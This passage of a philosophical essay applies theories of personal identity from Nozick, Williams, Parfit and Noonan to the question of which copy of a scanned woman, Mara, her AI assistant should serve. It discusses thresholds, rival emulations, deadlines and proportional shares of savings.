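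With these weights, the emulation in the crossed case scores 0.89 and the injured woman 0.42, which is below the threshold. The two emulations in the equal case tie at 0.89. In the unequal case, the biological copy leads 1.00 to 0.89, barely more than the required margin. The coefficient for the body is uncertain, and lowering it by one standard error would turn this case into a tie.

That near-tie may not apply to Mara's case. In the hyperspace story, one arrival has the traveller's exact body and appearance, but both come out of the same accident, and neither has simply carried on living. Mara's biological copy gets up from the scanner and goes home, and someone who cares little about keeping her looks might care a great deal about that continuity. The survey supports a default for two copies that emerge together, as in the equal case, better than it supports one for Mara's case.

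A default based on averages will also be wrong for some people. When Woike and colleagues grouped participants by their ratings, every group rated memory and personality highest, but the groups disagreed about the body and about friends. Some participants gave the continuity of their body a negative value, perhaps because they would have liked a different one. If Mara were one of them, she would want the assistant to count bodily continuity against a copy.

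People's answers also depend on wording. Bernard Williams predicted that people would judge the same procedure differently depending on whether it was described as moving a person's memories into another body or putting new memories into her existing one. Woike and colleagues report that later experiments confirmed this, and they described all five features in the same way to avoid favouring any of them. An assistant that asked Mara for her weights would need to be as careful, because its wording could influence her answer.

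"Character" could also mean several things. In earlier studies by Strohminger and Nichols, changes in moral values affected judgments of identity more than changes in memory or the rest of a personality, but participants in the hyperspace study ranked moral values below memory and personality. Woike and colleagues suggest that a change of morals may matter because it disrupts a person's dealings with others, rather than because her morals define her. They also point out that people in some earlier studies mostly forgot things, while in the hyperspace study an arrival without the traveller's memory has a stranger's memories instead. An assistant that scored character might get different results depending on whether it looked at Mara's sense of humour or her honesty.

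The participants answered as the traveller, before the split, which is the right point of view for estimating an original's weights. But they only decided who should get money, which in Mara's case is a question of benefit. Nobody asked them which arrival should give orders to the traveller's assistant or read her old letters, and Woike and colleagues suggest that different practical questions may call for different criteria. Someone could leave an inheritance to the arrival with her memories and still want the one with her body to decide about surgery.

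The assistant can't learn from surveys which copy is Mara. If Nozick was right that a person's own weighting sets the measure of closeness, other people's answers only help the assistant guess Mara's. If he was wrong and one measure is correct for everybody, a thousand people could still be mistaken about it. The assistant should therefore use a default from a survey until it has better evidence about Mara, and one clear statement from her should outweigh that default.

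### Chatbots that imitate a person

Nobody can make an emulation, but some AI systems already imitate particular people. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) discusses chatbots that companies and researchers build from what someone has written. After her best friend died in a traffic accident, Eugenia Kuyda fed their saved conversations into an AI system, which led to the Replika app. Strasser and colleagues trained GPT-3, now a very old language model, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Even experts found it difficult to tell its answers to philosophical questions from his, and non-philosophers did no better than chance. The team deleted the system after he died, as they had agreed with him.

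Such a chatbot could count as a continuer in Nozick's sense, because Dennett's books caused it to answer as it does, and it would have answered differently if he had held other views. Being close enough is much harder, because a chatbot has no part of the person's body. Under the first set of weights, it would have to inherit about 71 per cent of her memory and character to reach the 0.50 threshold. The survey weights would lower that to about 56 per cent. If Mara gave her body a weight of 0.60, no chatbot could reach the threshold.

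Whether a chatbot inherits memory at all is disputed. Karpus and Strasser consider a replica that has no conscious experience but uses information about someone's psychology to act as she would. If psychological connection to a person requires consciousness, the replica does not continue her to any degree. If consciousness is not required, the replica may extend what they call a sliver of her personhood, a little of what makes her who she is, but too little to continue her. They think a replica that kept everything about someone's psychology is as far off as teleportation.

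Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, sets consciousness aside and asks whether a judge can tell the imitation from the person. He turns the judge's success into a score:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

The imitation scores 1 if the judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.2 if the judge is right nine times out of ten. The score also depends on who is judging and for how long, since a husband will notice differences that a stranger would miss.

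Brunet thinks partial clones already exist in a limited sense. Some systems pass short tests of whether they seem human, and some built from interviews can reproduce a person's survey answers at a substantial fraction of the rate at which she repeats them herself. But he points out that these results don't show that a system could pass for Mara, or that it would go on as she would have over several years.

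Brunet expects a person's style and values to be easy to copy and the way the person changes to be hard. One reason is that a person lives with consequences she can't undo, while an operator can reset a clone. A clone that knows it can be reset may soon stop behaving like someone with something to lose. Brunet presents this as a conjecture that experiments could test.

But his score would be a poor closeness measure for Mara's assistant. It reflects only what the judge observes, so Nozick's double, formed by chance from stray molecules, would get a perfect score. Arnaud du Tilh would too, if the judges were villagers he had fooled. A high score is a good reason for the assistant to check more carefully who is writing to it.

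Today's imitations therefore probably fall well short of the threshold under any of the three sets of weights. Short conversations and questionnaires reveal something about character, but they do not measure how much of a person's memory a system has, and most of what Mara remembers was never written in a letter.

While Mara is alive, the threshold hardly matters, because she is far closer to herself than any chatbot is. After her death, a chatbot might be the only continuer left, and only the threshold would keep it from becoming the principal. Nozick's Vienna Circle survived with three of its twenty members, but a threshold that low would be dangerous here. Mara's own assistant has read forty years of her post and could probably write a convincing letter in her style, so a low enough threshold would make it her closest continuer and therefore its own principal.

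## When a claim depends on a rival elsewhere

Under Nozick's rule, an emulation who is Mara's only continuer loses Mara's assistant if a technician in another country starts a second emulation from the same scan, although nothing about the first has changed. Many philosophers think a theory of identity with this result can't be right, because whether someone is Mara shouldn't depend on a computer she has never heard of.

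### Two claimants to be Guy Fawkes

The objection goes back to a 1957 paper by Bernard Williams, published long before Nozick's theory. Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) reprints the main passage, about a man called Charles who has Guy Fawkes's memories. All the memories that can be checked are correct, and the rest are plausible and even explain facts that had puzzled historians. This might suggest that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body, but if this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time.

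The full argument needs a premise about rivals, which is step 4 here.

1. Suppose that having Fawkes's memories and character is enough to make Charles Fawkes.
2. Robert could acquire the same memories and character at the same moment, and his claim would be exactly as good.
3. Fawkes can't be in two places at once, so Charles and Robert can't both be Fawkes. Neither has the better claim, so neither of them is.
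4. Whether Charles is Fawkes depends only on Charles, Fawkes and the relations between them.
5. Those relations are the same whether or not Robert changes. Charles is not Fawkes if Robert changes, so he is not Fawkes if Robert stays as he was, and the supposition is false.

Noonan calls step 4 the "only x and y" principle. Williams applied it to another of his examples, which Nozick retells. A person enters a machine, disappears and emerges from a second machine ten feet to the left. Someone exactly like him could also have emerged from a machine on the right. Williams thought this possibility was enough to show that the man on the left was not the original, even if nobody came out on the right. By that reasoning no emulation could be Mara, since anyone with the file could start another.

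Williams wanted the duplication argument to support bodily theories of identity. Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999), a set of course notes, raises the objection that a body might also split into two working halves, which would make duplication a problem for every theory of identity over time. Williams answered that a body produced by splitting has a different history from one that continues without splitting, so we can tell them apart without looking at any rival.

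Noonan rejects this answer with a case in which surgeons destroy one half of Brown's brain and move the other half, with all his memories, into a new body. Anyone who thinks Brown would survive a transplant of his whole brain should think he survives this too. But if the surgeons had also transplanted the other half into a second body, the half in this body could still have had exactly the same history. A theory that bases personal identity on the brain therefore has the same problem as one that bases it on memory.

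### The ship that would never have existed

Nozick would not count Charles as Fawkes in any case, because nothing in the story connects Charles causally with Fawkes. Two emulations made from one scan are both causally connected to the person scanned, and in that case Nozick avoids the conclusion by rejecting step 4.

Besides the Vienna Circle, Nozick had a more general reason for ranking continuers by closeness. He argued that any idea of identity over time has to group together stages that differ somewhat, because if we demanded perfect likeness, nothing would last longer than an instant. He thought ranking continuers was the alternative to such a world. This is a good reason to let closeness matter but a weaker one to let rivals matter, because a theory could require a certain degree of closeness without ranking continuers.

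David Wiggins thought such ranking leads to absurdity. In a passage Noonan quotes, Wiggins imagines walking up to the ship rebuilt from Theseus's old planks and saying that it would have been Theseus's ship if the repaired one had not existed. He thought this was absurd because a thing could not have been a different thing from the one it is.

Nozick can avoid saying that a thing might have been something else. He thought of a ship as a series of stages through time, and he treated the stages as rival candidates for belonging to Theseus's ship. If the repaired ship had never existed, the stage now at the dock would have belonged to Theseus's ship, and there would have been no second ship. Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, agrees that closest-continuer theories need not imply that one thing might have been another.

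Noonan replies that the new position is just as absurd. After a double transplant, you could tell either patient that she was lucky the other operation went well, because otherwise she would never have existed. Her body would still have woken up with the same memories and first thoughts, but those memories and thoughts would have been the original person's. Noonan thinks this objection is conclusive. He argues that if a set of events makes up one person's history, it must do so wherever those events all occur, whatever else happens far away. He keeps this principle by holding, like Lewis, that two people were present before the operation.

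His argument seems strong to me as an argument about persons, but it implies that two people can be in one body, which many people would find as hard to believe as anything in Nozick.

In his review of Nozick's book, Williams also asked how my reason to fear what happens to a future person could depend on whether someone with a better claim to be me has been killed off. David Gordon complained in The New York Review of Books that Williams was passing off a philosopher's principle as common sense, and that Nozick had a whole section on why people care about their continuers. Williams replied that the section mostly explained why we should care about closest continuers if they are the best we can get, not why people are convinced that a closest continuer may not be enough. He added that Nozick's theory could still be correct. Parfit had the same worry and concluded that identity is not what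 matters.

### Heirs and houses

Baber points out that nobody minds when the identity of a house depends on outside facts. After a major remodelling, a tax assessor might declare it a different house and cancel the owner's tax break. An insurer might have to decide whether a ship taken apart and rebuilt is still the one on the policy. People can settle such questions by convention or for business reasons, but they feel strongly that their own survival can't depend on events that have no effect on them.

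Whether an assistant's loyalty is more like the insurance policy or more like survival depends on why the assistant owes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, John Locke called "person" a forensic term, one concerned with actions and their merit, so a theory of who someone is has consequences for how we should treat her. Nozick's rule similarly ties treatment to identity, since it rests on the assumption that the assistant owes its loyalty only to Mara herself. Under that assumption, the objection applies to the rule in full, because an emulation in another country ends Mara's existence and therefore her claim on the assistant.

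Someone could instead treat being the principal as a status, like being an heir. Suppose two sisters each expect half of their father's estate, and then a third sister, believed dead, comes home. The first two now get a third each, although nothing about them has changed. Noonan uses Peter Geach's term "mere Cambridge change" for this kind of change. Socrates undergoes one when Theaetetus grows taller than him. The sentence Wiggins thought absurd is ordinary when it is about a status, since anyone can say of a woman that she would have been the sole heir if her sister had not come home.

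So a claim can be reasonable even if it depends on whether there is a rival. But inheritance is a poor model for Nozick's rule, which gives two equally close emulations nothing. Two heirs with equal claims each get half, and it would be strange for the law to disinherit both because they were tied.

An heir's share also depends on other heirs because there is only so much money. Mara's savings are limited in the same way, and the assistant can't obey both emulations when their orders conflict. But both can read her letters, so the existence of a second emulation abroad gives the assistant no reason to withhold them from the first.

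The comparison with inheritance also creates a problem for the rule's defenders. A daughter whose share shrinks is still the same woman. If the assistant's duties can change in the same way without changing who anyone is, then those duties do not follow identity, and Nozick's theory of identity is no longer a reason to adopt the rule. Its defenders would have to show that it works well, as they would for a law of inheritance, but it works badly when rivals are hidden, late or deleted.

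### A hidden emulation

Suppose Mara's body dies in the scanner and the clinic starts one emulation, whom the assistant serves for two years. A technician secretly kept a copy of the file and started a second emulation on a private server that same morning. The two were equally close continuers of Mara from the beginning. According to the rule, the assistant has had no principal for two years and should not have paid any bills. According to Nozick's theory, Mara ceased to exist that morning, and nobody could tell, including the two emulations.

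To apply the rule correctly, the assistant would have to know that no equally close continuer was running anywhere, which it could not learn by talking to the emulation it serves. Noonan mentions the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's suggestion that you can verify a real change in a thing most directly by examining it where it is, whereas for a mere Cambridge change you have to look somewhere else. Here, the assistant would have to check every computer that could run the file. The clinic's records might show how many copies it made, but not a copy that somebody stole.

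In practice, the assistant would have to go by probability. If it thought there was a 2 per cent chance of a hidden twin, it would sensibly keep paying the bills, so the rule would make little difference to its actions unless the twin turned up. The emulation would then have to account for two years of spending.

The rule would also let anyone who held the emulation's file take away her money, letters and medical authority by starting a twin and telling the assistant about it. A thief could do this without going near her, and could blackmail her just by threatening to do it.

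A cut-off date would help with this. The assistant could announce that a duplication had taken place, wait 90 days and then count only the emulations it had heard about. Executors often deal with unknown heirs similarly, advertising for them and paying out after a set period. After day 90, the emulation could rely on her position, and a thief who started a twin the following year would gain nothing.

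The deadline would be unfair to a twin whom the thief had kept offline for the whole 90 days, because she would lose her claim before she could make it. It also makes sense only if being the principal is a status. If the assistant instead owed its loyalty to whoever is identical to Mara, a twin would end Mara's existence whether or not she met the deadline.

### A scan that starts ten years late

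In another version of the unequal case, the clinic scans Mara without harming her and stores the file. She goes home, and the assistant serves her for ten years, during which she sells her flat, loses touch with some friends and changes her mind about surgery. Then somebody runs the file as an emulation. The emulation asks who sold her flat, because it thinks it is still the day of the scan.

The woman easily remains Mara's closest continuer if the assistant follows her from one stage to the next. But if it compares her and her rival with Mara on the day of the scan, ten years of ordinary change count against her.

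The result is worse if Mara's body died in the scanner and the clinic started one emulation straight away and a second ten years later. The first emulation doesn't have a body, which would have raised her score. This table compares everyone with Mara on the day of the scan, using the first set of weights. The late emulation scores 0.70 in every row.

| Memory and character kept after ten years | Score of the woman with Mara's body | Her result against the late emulation | Score of the first emulation | Her result against the late emulation |
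|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | Wins | 0.63 | Ties |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | Wins | 0.56 | Loses |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | Ties | 0.42 | Loses |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | Loses | 0.28 | Loses |

An emulation who had kept four fifths of Mara's memory and character would lose her assistant to a copy who had been a stored file. That seems undeserved, since all the emulation did was live for ten years.

Nozick's remarks about overlap suggest the opposite. He wrote that when an old body lingers beside the new one, "the duplicate does not suddenly become the person after three years". Ten years of service should therefore be more than enough for the assistant to stay with the person it already serves.

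His global version secures this less clearly. As Noonan explains it, the local version picks the closest continuer even if her rival will live longer, while the global version picks the longest-lived continuer who is close enough over her life as a whole. An emulation might run for three hundred years, and the woman might have thirty left. If length of life counted for enough, the emulation would be Mara, and the assistant would have spent ten years serving somebody else. The assistant could not know whom to serve today without knowing how long each of them would live, whereas the local version at least depends on facts it can find out now.

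Moving loyalty after ten years would also cause problems with Mara's debts. Nozick saw a similar problem with crime. If a man could become the original person only after the old body died, he might commit a crime during the overlap and later claim that the original person did not exist in that body at the time. Nozick thought we could surely punish him anyway. Suppose the woman borrowed money in the sixth year to repair the roof. If the emulation now took over the savings, either the woman would be left with the debt and no money, or the emulation would have to repay the woman's loan.

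A cut-off date works well here because the assistant needs to know only when the clinic made the scan, when the emulation started, and whether the assistant already had a principal. A late emulation should not displace someone the assistant already serves.

The scan's date need not exclude the emulation if no rival is alive. Nozick considered a way of tracing a person in which, when one line ends without a continuer, we go back to the nearest earlier stage that something now continues closely enough. Suppose the woman dies ten years after the scan and somebody starts it the next day. On this way of tracing, the emulation is Mara with ten years missing. Nozick's remark about three years does not rule this out, since it concerned a duplicate who had lived alongside the original all that time. I think the assistant could reasonably accept the emulation, provided the dead woman had made no other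 arrangements.

### One emulation deletes the other

In the equal case, two emulations tie and the assistant serves neither. Suppose somebody then deletes the second. The first still scores 0.70, but she no longer has a rival, so if the assistant repeats the comparison, she goes from having no claim to being the principal and getting everything.

Noonan agrees with Nozick that a person about to divide would be unreasonable to pay a lot of money to have all but one of her tied continuers eliminated. But that judgment concerns the original's interests before the division. Afterwards, each emulation would gain the savings, the letters and the assistant by getting rid of the other, so the rule gives both a motive for what would be murder if emulations are people.

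It is also unclear whether deleting one emulation would bring Mara back. If the assistant follows her from one stage to the next, she ceased to exist when the emulations tied, and a later deletion can't restore her. If it compares everyone with Mara on the day of the scan, she exists again as soon as the rival emulation is deleted. Nozick compared a person with gaps in her existence to a watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together. But a repairer works on the watch itself, while the deletion doesn't change the surviving emulation.

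The assistant would have to know that the second emulation was gone. If a backup existed, somebody could restart her, and the survivor would lose her claim again. It would also matter who had deleted the second emulation and when.

A simple cut-off date could increase the danger that one emulation deletes the other. If the assistant compared them only once, on day 90, an emulation that deleted its rival on day 89 would gain a house, while a deletion on day 91 would achieve nothing. The assistant should instead count every emulation that had started running by the deadline, including any since deleted, so that neither could gain by removing the other.

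That would be hard on an emulation whose twin was lost in a power cut during the first hour. A rival who existed only briefly would shut her out permanently, much like the unfairness Nozick complained of when he wrote about a person's echo. If the second emulation stopped before either of them woke up, the assistant could treat her as never having started, and Nozick's tolerance of a one-minute overlap gives that some support. After a longer overlap, it could accept an innocent survivor and refuse one who had arranged the deletion, much as many legal systems stop murderers from inheriting from their victims. It would then need to find out who cut the power, which it couldn't learn by measuring closeness to Mara.

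## Parfit's argument: loyalty without identity

Under Nozick's rule, two equally close emulations get nothing because neither is Mara. Derek Parfit thought identity matters much less than this rule implies. On his view, someone who divides into two people may no longer exist and still have everything that matters in survival. He argued for this in his paper *Personal Identity* (1971) and developed it in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If he is right, an assistant might owe loyalty to both emulations without having to decide whether either is Mara.

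### Two successful operations

Parfit took his main case from the philosopher David Wiggins. In it, surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body, and both of the people who wake up have her character and seem to remember her life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the most skilled surgeons could not divide the lower brain without damaging the functions of the upper brain. But Parfit needed only the fact that people have survived losing half their brain and the assumption that a person can survive a brain transplant.

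As in Noonan's case of Brown, the patient would seem to survive if only one half of the brain were successfully transplanted. Parfit then asked about the case in which both transplants succeed: "How could a double success be a failure?"

Parfit considered whether the patient might survive as just one of the two people, but the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make her one rather than the other. He took more seriously the idea that she survives as a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. He imagined being able to disconnect his own hemispheres near the end of a maths exam, so that each could try a different method on the last problem before he reunited them. He would still be one person taking an exam. But after the double transplant, the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, and Parfit thought it would be intolerable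 to deny that they were different people.

Parfit also considered saying that the two people together make up the original patient. That would make counting people awkward. If the two fought a duel, there might be three people fighting, and one fatal shot might be both a murder and a suicide.

With the steps written out, the argument is as follows.

1. If the surgeons successfully transplant half of the patient's brain and destroy the other half, her relation to the person who wakes up contains everything that matters in survival.
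2. If they successfully transplant both halves, her relation to each of the two people is, in itself, just like her relation to the one person in step 1.
3. That relation does not lose anything that matters because she also has it to somebody else. Her relation to each of the two people therefore contains everything that matters.
4. She can't be identical to both, and nothing makes her identical to one rather than the other. So it is not true that she is identical to either.
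5. Everything that matters can therefore be present without identity, so identity is not what matters.

The third step is the easiest to resist. A woman might hate sharing her husband, her job and her face with somebody else. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993), Parfit mentions that the philosopher Peter Unger would regret the "loss of focus" that division brings. But regretting the operation is very different from regarding it as death. Parfit compared someone who regards it as death to a man who thinks a drug will kill him because it will double his years of life. In division the extra years run at the same time, which is strange and may be inconvenient, but the patient still gets them.

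Mark Johnston objected to the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Parfit thought the question of whether the patient would be one of the two people was empty, so he did not think the answer was definitely no. He compared it to asking whether a club that starts meeting again after some years is the same club or a new one with the same name and rules. Someone could know everything that had happened and still have no answer. Johnston accepted that the patient's relation to each person contains what matters, but thought this would count against the importance of identity only if the relation definitely wasn't identity. Parfit found this distinction implausible. He replied that if it matters greatly whether a later person is definitely not you, it is hard to see why it should not matter whether she definitely is.

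An assistant could be in the same position as someone asking about the club. Even with the clinic's full records, it might never learn which emulation is Mara, because there would be no further fact to learn.

### Relation R

Parfit held that what matters is a relation he called R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person's mind at different times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief or trait. Connectedness is strong when many such links hold at once, and continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

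The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Thomas Reid that separates direct psychological connection from continuity. A boy steals apples. As an officer of forty, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the theft. As a general of eighty, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the apples. If memory were the only link, the general would have no direct connection with the boy, but he would be continuous with him through the officer.

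People usually say that someone remembers an experience only if she had it herself, so ordinary talk of memory presupposes identity. Parfit therefore borrowed Sydney Shoemaker's idea of quasi-memory. You quasi-remember an experience if you seem to remember it, someone had it, and your apparent memory depends on it in the way memories normally do. Mara's emulation can quasi-remember earning the savings without claiming to be the person who earned them. Nozick's chance double, formed from stray molecules, quasi-remembers nothing, because none of his apparent memories came from anyone's experience.

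A person can be identical to at most one of two later people, but the definition of R sets no such limit. One scan of Mara can give two emulations her memories and intentions, and each then stands in R to her.

Connectedness also has degrees. Parfit imagined beings much like us who reproduce by dividing. Each is as close psychologically to its two immediate successors as you are to yourself tomorrow. Over many divisions, memories fade and new ambitions replace old ones, until a remote successor has no direct link to the first being, although an unbroken chain still joins them. Parfit thought connectedness (the direct links) mattered more than continuity (the chain), though he admitted in 1971 that he had not fully argued for this in the case of human lives.

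An assistant would need to follow Parfit on that point. If Mara's emulations copied themselves every few years for centuries, continuity alone would make all their successors principals, including some who had nothing of Mara's mind left.

The requirement that R have the right kind of cause is a more serious problem for emulations. Parfit believed that any cause would do, so R could run through a brain, a scanner or a computer file. But he later pointed out that the argument about the two operations doesn't establish this. Each person in that case has half of the patient's brain, so someone could accept all five steps and still think that R matters only when enough of the brain survives. The emulations have none of Mara's brain, so the claim that either preserves what mattered to her needs separate support.

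Kent (2019) gives a further reason for caution in *Replication Ethics*. He thinks Parfit may be right that nothing beyond psychological continuity is now known to be relevant to identity, but he can imagine discoveries that would persuade many people otherwise. He compares this to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a man might have been a child's father simply because everyone treated him as one. Genetics then revealed a biological fact that many families and courts came to care about. A future science of consciousness might similarly show that an emulation is not the person scanned, however well she remembers that person's life. People might disagree about how much that matters, as they still do about genetic fatherhood.

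### Two rules for the assistant

Parfit's view gives the assistant a rule only with the extra premise that the assistant owes its loyalty to whoever has enough of what mattered to Mara in surviving. The two obvious ways to apply that premise are to treat everyone above some level of R as a full principal, however many there are, or to give each copy loyalty in proportion to how much R she has.

The memory and character scores from the earlier comparison can serve as a rough measure. They are still invented, and so is giving them equal weight:

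R = (0.5 × memory) + (0.5 × character)

Mara's body is not counted, though Parfit allowed that physical continuity might matter slightly. He said the same of physical resemblance, which he thought could matter a great deal to a few very beautiful people. With a threshold of 0.50 and savings of £70,000, the rules give these results.

| Case | Copy | R | Threshold rule | Proportional share of savings |
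|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Biological copy | 1.00 | Principal | £35,000 |
| Unequal | Emulation | 1.00 | Principal | £35,000 |
| Crossed | Injured woman | 0.40 | Not a principal | £20,000 |
| Crossed | Emulation | 1.00 | Principal | £50,000 |
| Equal | Each emulation | 1.00 | Principal | £35,000 |

These rules do best in the equal case. Both emulations have a claim, and the assistant needn't treat them as strangers to the woman it worked for. The first emulation would no longer lose her standing because a second existed abroad, and neither could become a principal by deleting the other, since each already is one. An emulation who deleted the other could still gain £35,000, so a weaker motive for murder remains.

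In the unequal case, the emulation is entitled to nothing under Nozick's rule but has the same standing as the biological copy under Parfit's argument. The biological copy might reasonably object that she has lost half her savings just by having a scan.

If the emulation made nine copies of herself, eleven people would each have an R of 1.00, and the biological copy's share would fall from £35,000 to about £6,400. Many wills avoid a similar result by dividing money among branches of a family, so that a son's nine children don't reduce his childless sister's share. The assistant could likewise give half the savings to the biological copy and divide the other half among the ten emulations. That seems fair, but the division would then depend on when and how each copy came to exist, as well as on R.

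### Money, letters and orders

Benefit is the easiest part of loyalty to share between the copies. The assistant can divide the savings, and it can find a plumber for one copy in the morning and compare computing prices for the other in the afternoon. Separate accounts also give the copies less to argue about, because the biological copy can put her £35,000 towards the roof and the emulation can spend hers on computing.

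Dividing money by degree is possible in the crossed case, but unkind. The injured woman gets the smaller share because she has lost most of her memory, though the same injury has probably left her with the larger bills. The threshold rule is harsher, since at 0.40 she gets nothing.

Mara's old letters cause no problem in the equal and unequal cases, because each copy already remembers what they say. New letters can, because, as Parfit noted, the two later people are each continuous with the original but not with each other. If one emulation writes to the assistant about a new love affair, the other has no claim under R to know about it.

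Confidentiality is hard to apply by degrees in the crossed case. The assistant must either show the injured woman a letter or withhold it, and an R of 0.40 doesn't determine which. It could show her two letters in every five, but it would still have to choose them. Choosing the ones she remembers would help her little, since the letters she most needs may be about a mortgage or an illness she has forgotten.

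Authority over a single act can't come in degrees. Surgeons either perform the risky operation on the injured woman or they don't. If the assistant treats R as voting power, the emulation outvotes her by 1.00 to 0.40 whenever they disagree, so it decides every dispute with about 71 per cent of the total R. If the two have equal R, their votes cancel out, and the assistant has no instruction to follow.

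Each copy should surely decide about her own life, so the injured woman would decide about her surgery and the emulation about the computer that runs her. This follows from the ordinary view that an adult may refuse an operation on her own body, which would be just as true if her R were zero, so it doesn't depend on R. Some things would still be in dispute, such as whether to sell the flat and who may sign letters in Mara's name.

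### Wellbeing weighted by connectedness

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives a formula for concern that comes in degrees. To judge an outcome, an agent multiplies each individual's wellbeing by how much of the agent's own pattern that individual carries, and adds up the results:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here c(i) is individual i's connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1, and w(i) is their wellbeing. An egoist assigns a connectedness of 1 to herself and 0 to everyone else, while a utilitarian assigns everyone the same value.

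Hendrycks wanted to work out what an AI has reason to care about when people can copy, pause, split and update it. He then applied the formula to human ethics, and he hopes that an AI that shares a long private history with someone would come to treat that person's flourishing as part of its own interest. The formula wasn't meant to identify a principal. To use it for that, Mara's assistant would have to replace its own pattern with hers and ask how much of Mara each copy carries.

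Even then, the formula does not necessarily produce proportional shares. Suppose every pound adds the same amount of wellbeing, whichever copy gets it. In the crossed case, a pound adds 1.00 to the sum if it goes to the emulation and 0.40 if it goes to the injured woman, so the emulation should get the whole £70,000.

Proportional shares do follow if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of money, which economists often assume because an extra pound usually means less to someone who already has plenty. If *m* is a copy's share, one more pound then adds about c ÷ *m* to the sum. The best division makes this the same for both copies:

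0.40 ÷ *m*₁ = 1.00 ÷ *m*₂, with *m*₁ + *m*₂ = £70,000

The injured woman gets £20,000 and the emulation gets £50,000, as in the table. If the injured woman also needs a nurse, a pound does more for her and her share should rise. This is better than dividing the money by R alone, because the assistant considers what each copy needs as well as how much of Mara she carries.

Hendrycks's preferred measure of connectedness is less suitable. He treats a pattern as a collection of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece among everyone who carries it. If the pieces are independent, the formula is:

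c(i) = (1 ÷ H) × Σ H(X) ÷ n(X)

H is the total information in the pattern. The sum covers each piece X that individual i carries, where H(X) is the information in that piece and n(X) is the number of carriers. If Mara's copies are the only carriers, two identical emulations each have a connectedness of 0.50, and a thousand each have 0.001. In the crossed case, the injured woman carries 0.40 of the pattern, but the emulation also carries all of that, so her connectedness is 0.20 and the emulation's is 0.80.

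In the third step of his argument, Parfit held that a second success takes nothing away from the first, but here it halves the first emulation's weight. An emulation running on a computer in another country would again affect how much the assistant owed to the emulation it was dealing with.

It would also leave the emulations badly protected from each other. Suppose each has a wellbeing of 10 and a connectedness of 0.50, so that their total is (0.50 × 10) + (0.50 × 10) = 10. If someone deletes one of them, the survivor's connectedness rises to 1 and the total is still 10. Hendrycks accepts something similar for AI systems. If a thousand identical instances finish a coding task, he thinks shutting down 999 of them is closer to closing browser tabs than to killing a thousand people, provided they haven't yet built up different histories. He gives further reasons for restraint towards persons,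 based on the need for cooperation. An assistant that looks after people should object to a murder without needing those reasons, so it would do better to leave out the penalty for redundancy.

Hendrycks's estimates of connectedness for a typical person raise another difficulty. He gives the person herself 0.577, her spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085 and her best friend 0.020. A close AI companion would get 0.070 if it were sentient. He offers these figures only as illustrations, and they are a fair picture of how far someone's concern might extend. But an assistant that used them to decide whom to serve would treat Mara's husband and child, and perhaps itself, as minor principals. That would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake for a solicitor to think she works for her client's daughter because the client loves her.

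### From Mara's future to the assistant's duty

Parfit's argument has the same limit, because its premises are about what a person has reason to care about in her own future, while a duty of loyalty is held by someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates self-regarding concerns, such as survival and anticipation, from other-regarding ones, such as responsibility and compensation.

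Parfit (1987) describes a case in which a scanner makes a Replica of him without destroying his body, and the two meet. Parfit learns that he is about to die. The Replica tells him not to be concerned, because the Replica will take up Parfit's life, look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit's friends might never know the difference. Parfit says that, on his own view, he should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival.

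Suppose Mara's biological copy falls fatally ill a week after the scan. The thought of the emulation may comfort her, and if Parfit is right it should. But she still needs pain relief, and she may want her sister to visit. It would be inexcusable for a nurse to neglect her because the emulation was doing well, and equally inexcusable for her assistant to do so.

A more promising argument from Parfit's conclusion to the assistant's duty starts with Mara's interests before the scan, which the assistant served. If R with any cause is what matters, those interests included the future of each copy, just as they would have included her own future if nobody had scanned her. An assistant that abandoned one copy would neglect something Mara had reason to want it to protect.

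This is quite a good argument for benefit. A trustee looks after a dead client's children for much the same reason. It also helps with confidence, since Mara presumably wanted her later self to have her letters. It does less for authority, because children can't give the trustee orders just because their mother cared about them. Mara's copies have a stronger claim than the children, since each has her judgment and knows her plans. But when the copies disagree, her having had equal reason to care about both gives the assistant no reason to obey either one.

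Parfit thought that giving up ordinary beliefs about identity would weaken selfishness and the fear of distant death, and he welcomed that. At the end of the 1971 paper he asked whether this change would also weaken "loyalty to, or love of, other particular selves". He answered only with the hope that bad emotions depend on false beliefs more than good ones do.

### Loving a copy

Bernard Williams thought that duplication would be a disaster for love. Pomona College's *Reading Williams* (1999), a set of course notes, describes his distinction between person-types and person-tokens. If the word "roof" appears twice on a page, the page contains two tokens of one type. Similarly, two emulations from one scan of Mara would be two tokens of the Mara type. Someone who loved Mara purely for her mind and character would seem to love the type, so any token should satisfy him. A music lover can be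 happy with either of two equally good performances of a piece, but few husbands would feel that way about two tokens of their wife.

People change, so anyone who loves a friend for her character must love a fairly wide range of possible characters, and several copies could fall within that range. Pomona College's *The reduplication problem* (1999) accepts this but doubts that it settles the matter. Someone might love the real Mary Smith only for her mind and still love only her, since she has no copies. The mere possibility of copies doesn't mean that he loves many Mary Smiths. This reply is sensible for ordinary life, but it doesn't cover the case of Mara's assistant, which has two emulations writing to it.

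According to *What Matters in Love* (2018), Parfit accepted Williams's conclusion for copies that exist side by side, but not for a single replica who replaces the original. He thought our ordinary view of love could survive that replacement unharmed. The article argues that he underestimated how far Williams was making a claim about love itself. In Mara's case, Parfit's answer supports continued loyalty if her body dies and the clinic starts one emulation, but supports it less if the clinic starts two.

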